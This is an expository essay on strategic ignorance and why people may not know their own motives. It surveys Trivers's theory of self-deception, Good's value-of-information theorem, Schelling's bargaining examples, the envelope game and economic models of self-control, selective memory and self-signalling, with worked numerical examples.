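# Strategic ignorance and why people may not know their own motives

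## Why ignorance of one's own motives needs an explanation

Strategic ignorance is ignorance that benefits the agent who has it. Economists, biologists and psychologists use the idea to explain why some people turn down medical tests, why some negotiators would rather not hear an offer, and why people often give sincere but mistaken reasons for their actions. On this view, people do not know their motives because the ignorance is useful to them.

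In *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception* (2000), the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers describes an example from his own life. He wants to go to a place, C, but cannot justify the time and expense. When he gets a chance to go to B, which is close to C, he eagerly takes it. C comes to mind only once he is at B, where he can easily justify the extra distance. If someone had asked him on the way why he was travelling, he would have sincerely named his business at B. By his interpretation, that answer would have been wrong, because the wish to reach C had motivated the trip from the start.

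One such trip proves little, since C might have occurred to him at B because it was near. But Trivers says the pattern is common in himself, and repeated trips to B that all end at C are better evidence. He found the motive by looking at what he did, and an outsider could collect the same kind of evidence.

### Terms

A motive is the aim or incentive that actually explains an action, whether or not the person can name it. An introspective report is what a person says about their own mental states from looking inward. The reports discussed here are mostly about why the person acted. In the travel case, the motive was the wish to reach C, but the introspective report would have mentioned only B.

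Deliberate ignorance means choosing not to learn something that one could learn with little or no effort or expense. Strategic ignorance is any lack of information that benefits the agent. It includes deliberate ignorance, but also ignorance that evolution or some other shaping process produced without the agent deciding anything. Self-deception means forming or keeping a favourable belief, or failing to form an unfavourable one, by handling evidence in a biased way that serves a goal. Trivers uses the word more loosely, for any active misrepresentation of reality to the conscious mind.

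Discussions of strategic ignorance and self-knowledge often confuse three conditions: never acquiring information, storing it where the part of the mind that reports cannot use it, and holding a false belief. Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, shows the difference between plain ignorance and distorted belief. *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance*, by Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues, describes a woman with one parent who carries the mutation, which gives her a 50 per cent chance of carrying it too. If she declines the test and still believes that her chance is 50 per cent, she is ignorant but not mistaken. If she instead becomes sure that she is healthy, her evidence does not support her belief.

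Her brain does not contain the test result in either case. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, instead base their account on information that a person has but cannot report. They propose that one person can be both deceiver and deceived because conscious memories and attitudes are separate from unconscious ones, and controlled processes are separate from automatic ones. Information that a person cannot report can also coexist with a false belief, as in Trivers's 2000 model, where the organism stores true information in the unconscious mind and false information in the conscious mind.

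Evidence that people avoid acquiring information is not evidence that they cannot access information they already have. When people in an experiment decline to learn a fact, they never acquire it. A motive already influences the person who has it, so ignorance of a motive seems more like having information out of reach. Even that description may assume too much, because an aim can guide behaviour in a creature that has no beliefs about its own aims.

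### Why ignorance should not pay

A solitary organism has to deal with a complex and changing world, and Trivers sees almost no way for it to gain by misrepresenting that world to itself. The statistician I. J. Good proved a corresponding result in decision theory in 1967. He showed that a consistent decision-maker can never lower her expected payoff by making a free observation before she chooses.

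Ahmed and Salow illustrate the result in *Don't Look Now* with a $1 bet on a horse, Red Rum. The bettor gains a dollar if Red Rum wins and loses a dollar otherwise. Suppose she gives Red Rum a 0.5 probability of winning, so betting has an expected payoff of zero, the same as not betting. A tipster offers her a free forecast. She thinks there is a 0.4 probability that he will predict a win. Her probability that Red Rum wins would rise to 0.8 if he predicted a win and fall to 0.3 if he predicted a loss. These figures are consistent with her initial probability, since 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5.

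If the tipster predicts a win, she bets, and her expected gain is 0.8 − 0.2, or 60 cents. If he predicts a defeat, a bet would lose her 40 cents on average, so she doesn't bet. Her expected payoff before she hears him is therefore 0.4 × 60 cents, or 24 cents, compared with zero if she refuses to listen. She will still follow the tip and lose her dollar 8 per cent of the time, but Good's result concerns her average payoff. If the tipster were worthless, and her estimate stayed at 0.5 whatever he predicted, her expected payoff would be zero, the same as if she hadn't listened.

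The general proof rests on the same comparison. Let P(h, e) be the probability that hypothesis h is true and the observation comes out as e, and let u(a, h) be the payoff of act a if h is true. Then

∑ₑ maxₐ ∑ₕ P(h, e) u(a, h) ≥ maxₐ ∑ₑ ∑ₕ P(h, e) u(a, h).

The left side is the agent's expected payoff if she looks first and then picks the best act for each outcome e. The right side is her expected payoff if she chooses one act for all outcomes without looking. The left side cannot be smaller, because an agent who looks can still pick the act she would have picked blind, whatever the outcome. The two sides are equal when the same act is best whatever she observes.

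Others reached this conclusion before Good. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces it to an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and L. J. Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved a related theorem. He showed that every decision-maker does at least as well with one source of information as with another exactly when the second is equivalent to the first with noise added.

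Good's theorem applies to facts about oneself as it does to facts about horses, provided that they bear on a later choice. A lawyer who has left a firm without knowing whether she was escaping the long hours or the dull cases may choose her next firm badly as a result. If she learned her motive and found it irrelevant, she could ignore it. By this reasoning, self-knowledge is useful or at worst makes no difference, so a person who lacks it has missed a benefit that carried no risk.

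The theorem holds only under certain conditions. Ahmed and Salow point out that "free" means the agent gives up nothing to make the observation, not even time or other opportunities, and that making the observation must not affect any event on which the success of the available acts depends. The agent must also maximise expected utility and revise her beliefs by the standard rule of probability.

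They argue that the theorem can fail even for one person alone. Their example is an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of 60 directions. A glance narrows the position only to the true one and its two neighbours. If the hand points to 52, the viewer can tell only that it points to 51, 52 or 53, and two of those are odd. A glance therefore always makes the wrong answer about whether the number is odd or even seem more likely. Suppose someone can pay 60 cents for a bet on either answer and receive a dollar if it is correct. She will decline both bets if she doesn't look at the clock, but will buy the losing one if she does.

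The example depends on the premise that a person can receive evidence without knowing exactly what it is. Philosophers dispute that premise, as Ahmed and Salow acknowledge. The main explanations of hidden motives depart from Good's assumptions more obviously.

### Which assumption each explanation drops

One family of explanations drops the assumption that what a person knows has no effect on how others treat them. In the envelope game, one player can check what she would give up by cooperating before she cooperates, and her partner can see whether she checked. In Trivers's theory, a deceiver who is unaware of deceiving gives fewer signs of it. In the press-secretary model, the part of the mind that explains our conduct to others works without damaging information held elsewhere in the mind. These accounts face a special difficulty with motives, because a partner can watch someone decline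 to open an envelope but cannot watch someone decline to examine their own motives.

In another family of explanations, what a person wants can change between learning something and acting on it. Someone saving for a deposit may want to know her bank balance but avoid checking it before a night out, because she fears a high balance would tempt her to spend. Economists usually model this conflict as present bias, the extra weight people give to the immediate moment.

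Beliefs may please or hurt in themselves, contrary to the further assumption that information matters only as a guide to action. Readers of murder mysteries do not turn to the last page, and many people at risk of Huntington's disease would rather remain uncertain than learn that they will develop it. If beliefs do have this effect, a person can be worse off for learning something true. The same may hold for beliefs about one's character. In models of self-signalling, people choose an action partly for what it shows them about themselves, so they have some reason to leave an unflattering motive unexamined.

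A defender of Good's theorem can accept all these cases. According to the philosopher Gregory Wheeler, the standard Bayesian reply is that every apparent exception involves a hidden drawback to learning. Once the decision-maker counts that drawback, the problem becomes an ordinary trade-off. This reply saves the theorem, but it doesn't explain why learning one's own motive should have any drawback.

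### Explanations without strategy

The only disadvantage of knowing one's own motives may be the effort it takes. Trimmer and colleagues list the effort of gathering, storing and processing data among the reasons why selection might favour an animal that ignores useful information. Keeping track of why one does each thing takes attention, and the answer usually matters little.

People may also not know their motives because introspection never reached the processes involved. Nobody can report how they recognise a face, and nobody suspects a motive for that failure. Ahmed and Salow give a reason to expect such gaps when they discuss the ancient example of Chrysippus' dog. The dog comes to a place where three paths part, finds no scent on two of them and sets off down the third. It acts sensibly on its belief about where the quarry went, though it has no idea that it has beliefs. If acting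 on a belief does not require knowing that one has it, acting on a motive may not require knowing the motive either. On this account, self-knowledge is an extra capacity, and it is normal to lack it.

These explanations predict different patterns of error from the strategic ones. If effort were the only explanation, people should know their motives better when more depends on knowing them. If either effort or limited access were the only explanation, there would be no special reason for people to miss shameful motives more often than creditable ones. Strategic accounts predict that people chiefly miss the motives that would embarrass them. Finding that pattern would support the strategic accounts but not prove them, because a person who cannot detect the real motive and has to guess may well guess a respectable one.

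### The process and the reason for it

It is easy to confuse the question of what happens in a person who misstates a motive with the question of why natural selection might have favoured minds in which this happens. Trimmer and colleagues use the biologist Niko Tinbergen's scheme, which separates four ways of explaining a trait: by its mechanism, its function, its development in the individual and its evolutionary history. The claim that hidden motives help people to deceive others is about function, so it does not imply that anyone aims at ignorance or feels relief at achieving it.

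Trivers describes a habit of his own that does not always serve its proposed function. He reports that for at least 40 years he has pocketed other people's pens, lighters and chalk without noticing before, during or just after the act. He suggests that being unaware lets him be honestly surprised if someone challenges him and keeps the theft from interrupting whatever else he is doing. But he also pockets his own chalk while lecturing, which leaves him none to write with, and he once carried off a Jamaican school principal's keys. A claim about function concerns average advantage over many generations, so misfires like these do not refute it, and one person's habits can hardly confirm it.

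The word "motive" can obscure the difference. In *The Elephant in the Brain*, Simler and Hanson (2017) observe that people who look inward at their reasons for using medicine find only the wish for health. They infer further motives from behaviour, chiefly the wish to show others that one cares. In *Hidden Motives*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson explains that he and Simler were looking for "distal motives", the genetic and cultural pressures that shaped a behaviour.

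A pressure of that kind is not by itself a motive in the sense defined above. People like sugar because sweet food nourished their ancestors, but someone who asks for cake without mentioning this is not deceiving herself. To show that a person has a hidden motive, one has to show that the aim influences that person's behavior now. For instance, it would be evidence of a hidden motive if someone who says he gives to charity out of sympathy gave much less whenever no one could find out.

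### A short history

Sigmund Freud and his daughter Anna treated self-deception as a defence in which the mind pushes painful thoughts and unwelcome impulses out of awareness. In their view, the benefit was internal to the person. The economist Thomas Schelling gave a social reason for ignorance in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), though he was writing about bargaining and had no theory of the unconscious. He pointed out that a threat does not work on someone who cannot receive it, so being unreachable can be an advantage.

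In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, Trivers argued that deceit among animals favours the ability to detect it, and that detection in turn favours deceivers who are unconscious of some facts and motives. The following year, *Why You Do What You Do*, a Time magazine feature on evolutionary theories of social behaviour, brought the idea to a wide public. It also reported the zoologist Richard Alexander's similar view that selection had probably worked against people becoming conscious of their selfish motives.

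Economists approached the subject differently in the 2000s. Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti (2000) and Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2002) described agents who follow the rules of probability and still have reason to avoid information. Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker (2005) went further and let agents choose their beliefs, which makes their decisions worse. These models mostly concern facts such as a person's health risks or abilities, so applying them to motives requires a further argument.

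The best-known popular account of the evolutionary idea is psychologist Robert Kurzban's *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* (2010), which compares the talking part of the mind to a press secretary. Simler and Hanson then extended the idea to institutions such as charity, education, politics and religion in *The Elephant in the Brain*. Publishers Weekly noted in its review that they presented the book as a synthesis and did not claim the central idea as their own.

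Research on deliberate ignorance had meanwhile become a field of its own. Hertwig and Engel (2020), in *Deliberate Ignorance*, brought together psychologists, economists, historians, lawyers and philosophers, and the chapter by Trimmer and colleagues comes from that volume. The editors' list of functions has six entries:

- regulating emotion and avoiding regret
- preserving suspense and surprise
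- improving performance
- gaining a strategic advantage or escaping responsibility
- staying impartial
- keeping the amount of information manageable

Hertwig and Engel define deliberate ignorance as a conscious choice not to seek or use information. Trivers made no such choice about C, so Hertwig and Engel's list applies to hidden motives only by analogy.

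## Game-theoretic models in which visible ignorance pays

Good's theorem assumes that nobody else responds to the agent's observation. In bargaining, however, what one negotiator knows can change what the other demands.

### Ignorance as a bargaining strength

Schelling, in the 1980 reissue of *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes two parachutists who have landed in different places and need to meet. Both dislike walking, and they cannot talk to each other. In one version, the first knows where the second has landed, the second doesn't know where the first is, and both know this. When Schelling posed the problem in an informal questionnaire, most people in the second role chose to stay where they were, and virtually all of those in the first role chose to walk the whole way.

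The second parachutist does well because he does not know where the first is and cannot walk to meet her. She knows this, so she has nothing to gain by waiting for him. If he found out where she was, he would probably have to walk halfway. Schelling thinks a radio that transmits but does not receive may be even better, because its owner can announce that he will wait where he is, and nobody can make him a counteroffer.

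Schelling explains in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that being unreachable protects people from a threat only if the person making it knows they are unreachable before committing himself. A racketeer who doesn't know that his customer is away may commit himself to a threat that the customer never hears, and both lose when he carries it out.

Schelling treats ignorance as one of several ways to gain by giving something up. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. He makes a binding bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, so a seller who sees the bet must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

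The buyer has given up an option, whereas the parachutist lacks information. Ribbonfarm's essay *Cooperative Ignorance* illustrates the difference with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. One driver can throw her steering wheel out of the window or black out her windscreen, and either trick works only if the other driver notices. With the windscreen blacked out, she can still swerve but can't see when she needs to.

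### The envelope game

In the envelope game, one side's ignorance can benefit both sides, whereas in the examples above it works against the other side. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak designed the game in *Cooperate without looking* (2015) to explain why people trust those who help without first working out what they would have to give up. For example, a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper makes a better impression than one who first asks how long it is.

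Their version is a repeated game. Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, reduced it to a single encounter between two players, here called the helper and the partner. It has four stages:

1. Chance sets the cost of helping at high or low, and a sealed envelope contains the result. Both players know how likely each cost is.
2. The helper decides whether to open the envelope. Opening it is free, and her partner sees whether she does.
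3. The partner decides whether to rely on her or leave. If he leaves, both get zero.
4. If he stays, the helper either cooperates or lets him down.

Christian Hilbe and Laura Schmid, in a chapter of Hertwig and Engel's *Deliberate Ignorance*, give figures that make the game easy to solve. If the helper cooperates, she and her partner each gain 6, but she also loses either 1 or 7. Cooperating therefore leaves her with a net gain of 5 or a net loss of 1. If she does not cooperate, she gains 1 and he loses 12.

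Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, working out the best choice at the last stage and then moving back one stage at a time. Let h be the probability that the cost is high.

At stage 4, a helper who has looked cooperates if the cost is low, since 5 is more than 1, and lets her partner down if it is high, since 1 is more than −1. A helper who has not looked must decide by her average payoff from cooperating, which is 6 − [7h + (1 − h)], or 5 − 6h. This is at least as much as the 1 she gets from letting her partner down, as long as h is no more than 2/3.

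At stage 3, the partner can predict all this. If he stays with a helper who has looked, he gets 6 when the cost is low and loses 12 when it is high, an average of 6 − 18h, so he should stay only if h is at most 1/3. If she has not looked, he can count on getting 6 if h is at most 2/3, and he should leave if h is higher.

At stage 2, the helper compares the two responses. If h is below 1/3, she should look, because her partner will stay anyway. If h is above 2/3, he will leave whatever she does. Between 1/3 and 2/3 he stays only if she keeps the envelope closed, so she does better not to look.

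The average payoffs when high and low costs are equally likely are as follows.

| Course of the game | Helper | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| She does not look, he stays, she cooperates | 2 | 6 |
| She looks, he leaves | 0 | 0 |
| She looks, he stays anyway, she cooperates only if the cost is low | 3 | −3 |

The helper gains 2 by not looking, even though she will regret her choice half the time. She loses by looking only because her partner reacts to it. The third row shows that if he were certain to stay, looking would raise her payoff from 2 to 3, which is consistent with Good's theorem.

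The result also depends on how much the partner loses when she lets him down. If he lost 3 instead of 12, his average payoff with a helper who looks would be 6 − 9h. He would then tolerate looking up to h = 2/3, and ignorance would have no advantage at any value of h. Hilbe and colleagues find in general that cooperation without looking is most likely when defection can harm the partner greatly but benefits the helper only slightly. It is also more likely when the occasions that tempt her most are those on which he would lose most.

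### Repeated encounters

In the original game, the partner decides after each round whether to go on, and if he does, another round follows with probability w. The helper receives a payoff of a each round she cooperates, so steady cooperation earns her an expected total of a/(1 − w). Her payoff from defecting is tL when the temptation is low and tH when it is high.

If her partner ends the relationship as soon as she looks, she may as well defect once she has looked. Not looking is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, if

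a/(1 − w) ≥ (1 − h)tL + h tH.

If her partner objects only to defection, she can look every time and still cooperate. But this is an equilibrium only if a/(1 − w) ≥ tH, because she must be willing to cooperate even when she knows the temptation is high.

Suppose that a is 1 and w is 0.8, which makes the relationship worth 5. Defecting yields 2 in four rounds out of five and 12 in the other. The average temptation is 4, so a helper who never looks has no reason to defect. One who looks will eventually see a 12 and defect. Hoffman and colleagues describe this effect as smoothing the temptation, because only the average matters to a helper who does not look.

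The repeated game has more than one equilibrium. It is always an equilibrium for helpers to defect and partners to leave, however valuable the relationship could have been. The model therefore shows that visible ignorance can support trust, but it does not predict that trust will develop. Hilbe and colleagues also note that, oddly, the equilibrium in which helpers do not look requires a helper who has once looked to defect ever after, even when the temptation is low. In their single-encounter game, each set of payoffs has only one solution, and a helper who looks still cooperates when it is in her interest.

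### How the players could get there without calculating

Hardly anyone who agrees to proofread a paper has done backward induction first. To find out whether simple imitation could lead to the same behaviour, Hilbe and colleagues simulated a population of 100 helpers and another of 100 partners. At the start, every helper kept the envelope closed and defected, and every partner left. From time to time one individual compared payoffs with another in the same population and decided whether to copy that individual's strategy. If the other earned D more, the probability of copying was

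1 / (1 + exp(−βD)),

where β measures how strongly success affects imitation. When β is 0, people copy at random, with a probability of one half. When β is 1, someone who sees another person earning 2 more copies them about 88 per cent of the time. Occasionally an individual switched to a random strategy, which brought in behaviour that nobody had yet tried.

With the payoffs used in the simulations, backward induction favours ignorance when the chance of a high temptation is between about 29 and 75 per cent. In a run with the chance at 60 per cent, helpers soon stopped looking and cooperated, and partners stopped leaving. At 90 per cent, partners nearly always left. At 20 per cent, partners let helpers look and put up with the occasional defection, and about 80 per cent of games ended in cooperation. The results no longer matched the theory when a strategy's success had little effect on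 whether it was imitated. All strategies were then about equally common, and only about a quarter of games ended in cooperation.

Hoffman and colleagues obtained a similar result for the repeated game with the replicator dynamic, a standard model in which strategies spread in proportion to their payoffs. From random starting mixtures, populations settled on either general defection or one of two forms of cooperation. In the first form, all the helpers cooperated without looking, which lasted only if enough partners would leave anyone who looked. In the second, partners punished only defection, and some helpers looked while others did not.

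These dynamics require very little understanding. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* points out that someone who understood a game would compare her own options and would not need to copy successful people. A population could therefore come to avoid looking even if none of its members knew why the habit was useful. Hoffman and colleagues think this is usually what happens, and that looking simply feels wrong to most people.

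### Not looking as a signal

In the models so far, the partner knows what the helper wants, and only the cost is uncertain. Hilbe and Schmid also consider a variant in which helpers differ, and not looking signals that a helper is a favourable type.

Suppose a writer asks two colleagues to proofread a paper. The first would do it however long the paper was, and the second only if it was short. The first loses nothing by agreeing without asking about the length, because the answer would not change her decision. The second risks agreeing to a job she would have refused. If she loses 3 on average by taking this risk, and the trust she could win by not asking is worth 2, she will ask and the first colleague won't, so the writer can tell them apart. If the trust were worth 4, neither would ask, and the writer could not tell which colleague was which.

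In the basic game, ignorance changes what the helper will do, whereas in this variant it reveals what she would have done anyway. An example from Hoffman and colleagues fits this variant better. They imagine a politician who opposed gay marriage until it became popular and now supports it. They argue that women's-rights activists will distrust him too, even if he has always been on their side, because he seems likely to drop any cause that no longer benefits him.

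Signalling brings motives into the model, since the author wants to know why each colleague helps. The author is uncertain about the motive, but the devoted colleague may know that she is devoted, and her silence would be just as informative if she did.

### The observability condition

All of these results require that others can tell whether the agent is ignorant. With the payoffs in the table, a helper who looked in secret while her partner believed she had not would earn 3 instead of 2, and his payoff would fall from 6 to −3. She would therefore always look if she could do so unseen. Her partner would expect this and leave, and both would get nothing.

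Hilbe and Schmid deny that people can commit themselves by privately forgetting or misconstruing what they know, since they would always do better to look in secret. Schelling had already remarked that no player can persuasively commit himself to forget something. The solutions he describes rely on other people or on visible behaviour. Companies give trade secrets to a statistical bureau that has promised to destroy the individual figures once it has computed the totals. Soldiers facing a riot should keep moving, catch nobody's eye and stay impassive, so that the crowd can see that they are not taking in its threats.

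The partner does not have to catch every secret look. Suppose he catches one with probability q, leaves if he does, and never suspects an innocent helper. With the payoffs in the table, looking in secret earns the helper 3(1 − q) on average. This is less than 2 if q is greater than 1/3, so a partner who catches half of all secret looks would deter her from looking in secret.

Hoffman and colleagues argue that people can often detect looking. Someone who weighs up a decision tends to answer more slowly, with wider pupils and a faster heartbeat, and she may ask questions that give her away. This is convincing in some cases. For example, it is hard to find out how long a paper is without asking or opening the file. But a slow answer shows only that a person is thinking. She may be checking her diary or wondering whether she is competent to help.

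The economist Robert Frank proposed in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that love visibly commits people to stay with their partners. Critics replied that evolution could produce people who show every sign of love and still leave when it suits them. Hoffman and colleagues think their own assumption is more realistic because it allows that people can still leave. They assume only that nobody can secretly look at what they would gain by leaving, and they admit that nobody has yet shown this to be true of love.

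The assumption is weaker than Frank's but open to a similar objection. A person who could look without showing it would do better than everyone else, so selection would favour that ability if it arose. The simulations by Hilbe and colleagues do not test this, because partners always know whether a helper has looked and no helper can look in secret. Hilbe and colleagues acknowledge that their model requires that people cannot evolve to pretend not to have looked.

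For ignorance to pay in the single-encounter game, the helper must also remain ignorant after her partner decides to stay. If she could open the envelope then, she would, and he would have no reason to care that it was closed when he decided. This requirement is weaker in the repeated game, because a partner who sees her look late can still end the relationship after that round.

### From hidden costs to hidden motives

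The envelope hides only the cost of helping, and nothing in the game prevents the helper from knowing her own motives. A helper who calculates would deliberately avoid learning the cost and would be able to explain exactly why: she wants her partner's trust, and she would lose it by looking.

If she has picked up the habit by imitation, she may explain it differently, perhaps by saying that it would be rude to ask. Her answer leaves out the benefit that made the habit spread, but it may still be correct because, as with the taste for sugar, that benefit need not be her motive. Hoffman and colleagues go further and argue that authentic altruism is possible under the model. People who attend only to the good they can do for others win more trust, and this can outweigh what they give up by being generous. If such a person says "I did it to help," she is right about her motive, so the model gives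 a reason why some flattering reports would be true.

Ignorance of a cost also affects behaviour in a way that ignorance of a motive need not. A helper who has not seen the cost cannot respond to it, so her partner can rely on her. But a motive can influence a person who has never examined it. Suppose a man visits his elderly aunt because he hopes to inherit her house, but believes he goes out of affection. If he would stop visiting as soon as she left the house to someone else, his ignorance does not protect her. It may make him more convincing, as in Trivers's theory, but he would still be an opportunist, whereas the helper really is trustworthy as long as she keeps the envelope closed.

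The envelope game applies to his case only if knowing his motive would change what he does. If he admitted to himself that he wanted the house, he might start asking about the will and visit less when his prospects looked poor. As long as he did not admit it, he would never check his prospects, and his aunt could count on him through small changes in her plans. She would notice if he asked about the will, but she could not tell whether he had examined his motive in private.

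This assumption is hard to reconcile with the claim that the house is his motive. The house does not explain his visits if they do not depend on his prospects at all, but his ignorance gives his aunt no security if they follow every change in his prospects. The argument works only if the incentive shapes his conduct over the long run without his responding to each change in it.

Hoffman and colleagues similarly suggest that whether people fall in or out of love depends on the temptations they generally face. A lasting change in their prospects should therefore matter, while a single attractive alternative should not. They give the example of someone who falls out of love after becoming unexpectedly successful. Such a person might sincerely say that the feeling had faded. Hoffman and colleagues present these predictions as implications of their model and report no data on them. Showing that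 a hidden motive was at work would require evidence that the change in prospects caused the change in feeling, and that the person did not know it.

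## Economic models of ignorance within one person

The observability condition is easier to meet when the other player is the same person at a later time. If she declined to learn something on Friday, she still doesn't know it on Saturday unless she finds out then. She also usually remembers what she did, even when she can no longer say why. Some economists therefore model a person as a series of selves, each in charge for a short time. Others divide the mind at a single moment into a part that acts and a part that judges the action.

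### Avoiding facts for the sake of self-control

Economists usually model present bias by assuming that a person multiplies the value of everything in the future by a number below 1. If the number is 0.6, a harm of 10 tomorrow counts as 6 today. While a pleasure and the harm that follows it are both in the future, she discounts them equally, so the comparison between them isn't biased. She gives the pleasure extra weight only once she can have it immediately.

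Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, apply this to someone who can consume a good that affects her later welfare. She doesn't know how large the effect is, but she can sample evidence about it for free. She cannot bind her later selves to any decision about consuming or learning. Carrillo and Mariotti show that she may stop sampling before she knows the size of the effect.

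These numbers are illustrative and do not come from their article. A drink on Saturday gives a pleasure of 3 and may cause a harm of 10 later. The probability of harm is either 0.4 or 0.8, and she thinks the two are equally likely. She could find out which is correct on Friday.

If she doesn't find out the risk, she puts it at 0.6 on Saturday. The expected harm is 6, which present bias reduces to 3.6. This is still more than 3, so she abstains. She also abstains if she has learned that the risk is 0.8. But if she has learned that it is 0.4, present bias reduces the expected harm from 4 to 2.4, and she drinks.

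On Friday she doesn't want that to happen. The pleasure and the harm are both still in the future, so she compares 3 with 4 and sees a loss of 1. Learning the risk would lead to this loss half the time, so the average loss is 0.5. She multiplies future losses by 0.6, so on Friday she would give up as much as 0.3 to avoid learning the risk.

The result depends on the numbers. On Friday she would approve of the drink only if the risk were below 0.3, but on Saturday she drinks if it is below 0.5. Information hurts her when it reveals a risk between these limits. If the possible risks were 0.2 and 0.9, she would again abstain in ignorance, but learning that the risk was 0.2 would lead her to take a drink that she would have approved of on Friday. If she would drink in ignorance, information could only help, because it might stop her. Ignorance therefore supports self-control only in someone who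 is worried enough to abstain without knowing the risk.

However, if she can still look up the risk on Saturday, she will want to, because if it is 0.4 she can have a drink, which she then values 0.6 more than abstaining. She has a reason not to look only if the choice will come up again. Suppose she expects four more such Saturdays on average and will remember what she learns. If she learns that the risk is 0.4, she gains 0.6 today, but she will also drink on the later Saturdays, and from today's standpoint each of those drinks is a loss of 0.6. The total is 0.6 − 2.4, or −1.8. The chance that she learns this is one half, so looking makes her 0.9 worse off on average.

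This reasoning works only if she expects not to look in later weeks either. If she will look next Saturday anyway, holding back today achieves nothing. Never looking and always looking can therefore both be stable habits, and she is better off at every stage if she never looks. Carrillo and Mariotti prove more generally that equilibria in which learning stops make some of the person's selves better off, and none worse off, than learning everything would. In the example, she could not keep up the habit of not looking if she knew which Saturday was the last. She would look on that day, so she would have no reason to hold back the week before, and so on back to the first Saturday.

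Present bias can also make ignorance attractive for the opposite reason, that it weakens restraint. *Strategic Self-Ignorance* (2016), a working paper with an experiment on calorie information, models people who dislike feeling guilty and avoid learning about future harm so that they can enjoy themselves now. Refusing to read a calorie label therefore does not, on its own, show whether someone is trying to keep to her diet or to ignore it.

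This is harder to apply to motives. Suppose a man believes he gave up drinking for his health, but really did it to keep his wife, who has since left. If he discovered this, he might decide he had no reason to stay sober. But if his sobriety depended on wanting to keep her, that motive stopped working when she left, whether or not he knew about it. His ignorance can protect his sobriety only if his mistaken belief that he quit for his health has itself become a reason to stay sober.

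### Confidence and selective memory

Ignorance can also help a person make an effort. Bénabou and Tirole (2002), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, argue that confidence in one's abilities generally strengthens motivation and is therefore valuable to people with imperfect willpower. In their model, a person does not know her own ability, and she can influence her later beliefs about it through what she remembers.

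Suppose a student's project will cost her 5 in effort and bring her 10 later if it succeeds. Beforehand, she wants to do it if the chance of success is above one half. When the day comes, present bias reduces the reward to 6 in her eyes, so she will start only if the chance is above five sixths. Her chance is 0.9 if she passes an early test and 0.6 if she fails it. After a failure, the project is still worth doing by her earlier standard, since the expected reward is 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the effort is 5, but she won't start. She would start if she forgot the failure and still believed her chance was 0.9.

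Forgetting can also do harm. If the failed test had shown that her chance of success was only 0.3, forgetting it would leave her confident enough to spend 5 for an average return of 3. Bénabou and Tirole therefore weigh the motivating effect of confidence against the risk of overconfidence.

Their agents follow the rules of probability, so a student who knows that she tends to forget failures will not be reassured when she remembers none. If she fails a fifth of her tests and forgets every failure, her chance after a blank memory is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.84, which is just enough to make her start. If she fails half of them, her chance is 0.75, and she won't start even when the test went well. She would then do better with an accurate memory, because she would at least work after a success. But she cannot commit to remembering accurately, because after any single failure, forgetting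 would help her as long as her later self took a blank memory as good news.

Bénabou and Tirole find that positive thinking can make a person better off, but that people may pursue it even when it is self-defeating. Their model typically has several equilibria, so people in the same circumstances may form different memory habits. An earlier version, Tirole and Bénabou's *Self-Confidence* (2000), uses selective memory to explain why most people overrate their abilities and accomplishments.

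Trimmer and colleagues describe how someone could protect her confidence without forgetting anything. A person who hopes to become a professor might be discouraged if she recognised that all the current professors were of the opposite sex, and that discouragement could make her more likely to fail. They suggest she might be subconsciously aware of the pattern and consciously choose not to look into it.

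Selective memory is closer to a hidden motive than declining a test is, because the person once had the information. Someone might remember doing a colleague a favour but forget that she had wanted one in return. *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) describes economic models of this type, in which later selves recall what the person did but not the motive. Such models can explain why people misremember their motives, but not why Trivers would have given the wrong reason for his trip while he was still on his way to B.

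### Acts as evidence about oneself

Bodner and Prelec proposed a model in 1995 in which people lack insight into themselves at the moment they act. It concerns a characteristic, θ, that matters to the person, that she cannot discover by introspection and that her actions may reveal. It might be her generosity or her willpower. She learns about it as an observer would, from what she does. If θ° is its actual value, her total utility from choosing x is

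V(x, θ°) = u(x, θ°) + λ ∑ v(θ) p(θ | x),

where the sum runs over all the values that θ might have. The first term, outcome utility, is what she gets from x itself. The second is diagnostic utility, the pleasure or pain of what x tells her about herself. In it, v(θ) is how good it would feel to discover that her characteristic was θ, p(θ | x) is the probability she gives to θ after seeing herself choose x, and λ is the weight of such discoveries in her choices.

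In an example with invented numbers, a woman is deciding whether to give to a beggar. Giving costs her 2. The beggar's relief is worth 3 to her if she is generous and 1 if she is not, so outcome utility favours giving only if she is generous. She thinks both are equally likely. Being sure that she is generous would be worth 4 to her, and being sure that she is not would be worth nothing.

Suppose she is ungenerous. If she takes her acts at face value, she will conclude from giving that she is generous. Giving then yields 1 − 2 + 4 = 3, while refusing yields 0, so she gives. If someone asks her why, she will say she cared about the beggar. She will be sincere but mostly wrong, because she would have walked past without the good news about herself.

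She may instead understand that even ungenerous people give in order to feel generous. She then learns nothing about herself from giving. She still thinks there is a one-half chance that she is generous, and that belief is worth 2 to her. If she refused, however, she would learn that she is ungenerous. Giving yields 1 − 2 + 2 = 1, so she still gives, to avoid that bad news.

This is the first of the models in which a person gives a false report about a present motive. The woman does so only if she fails to take into account her wish to think well of herself.

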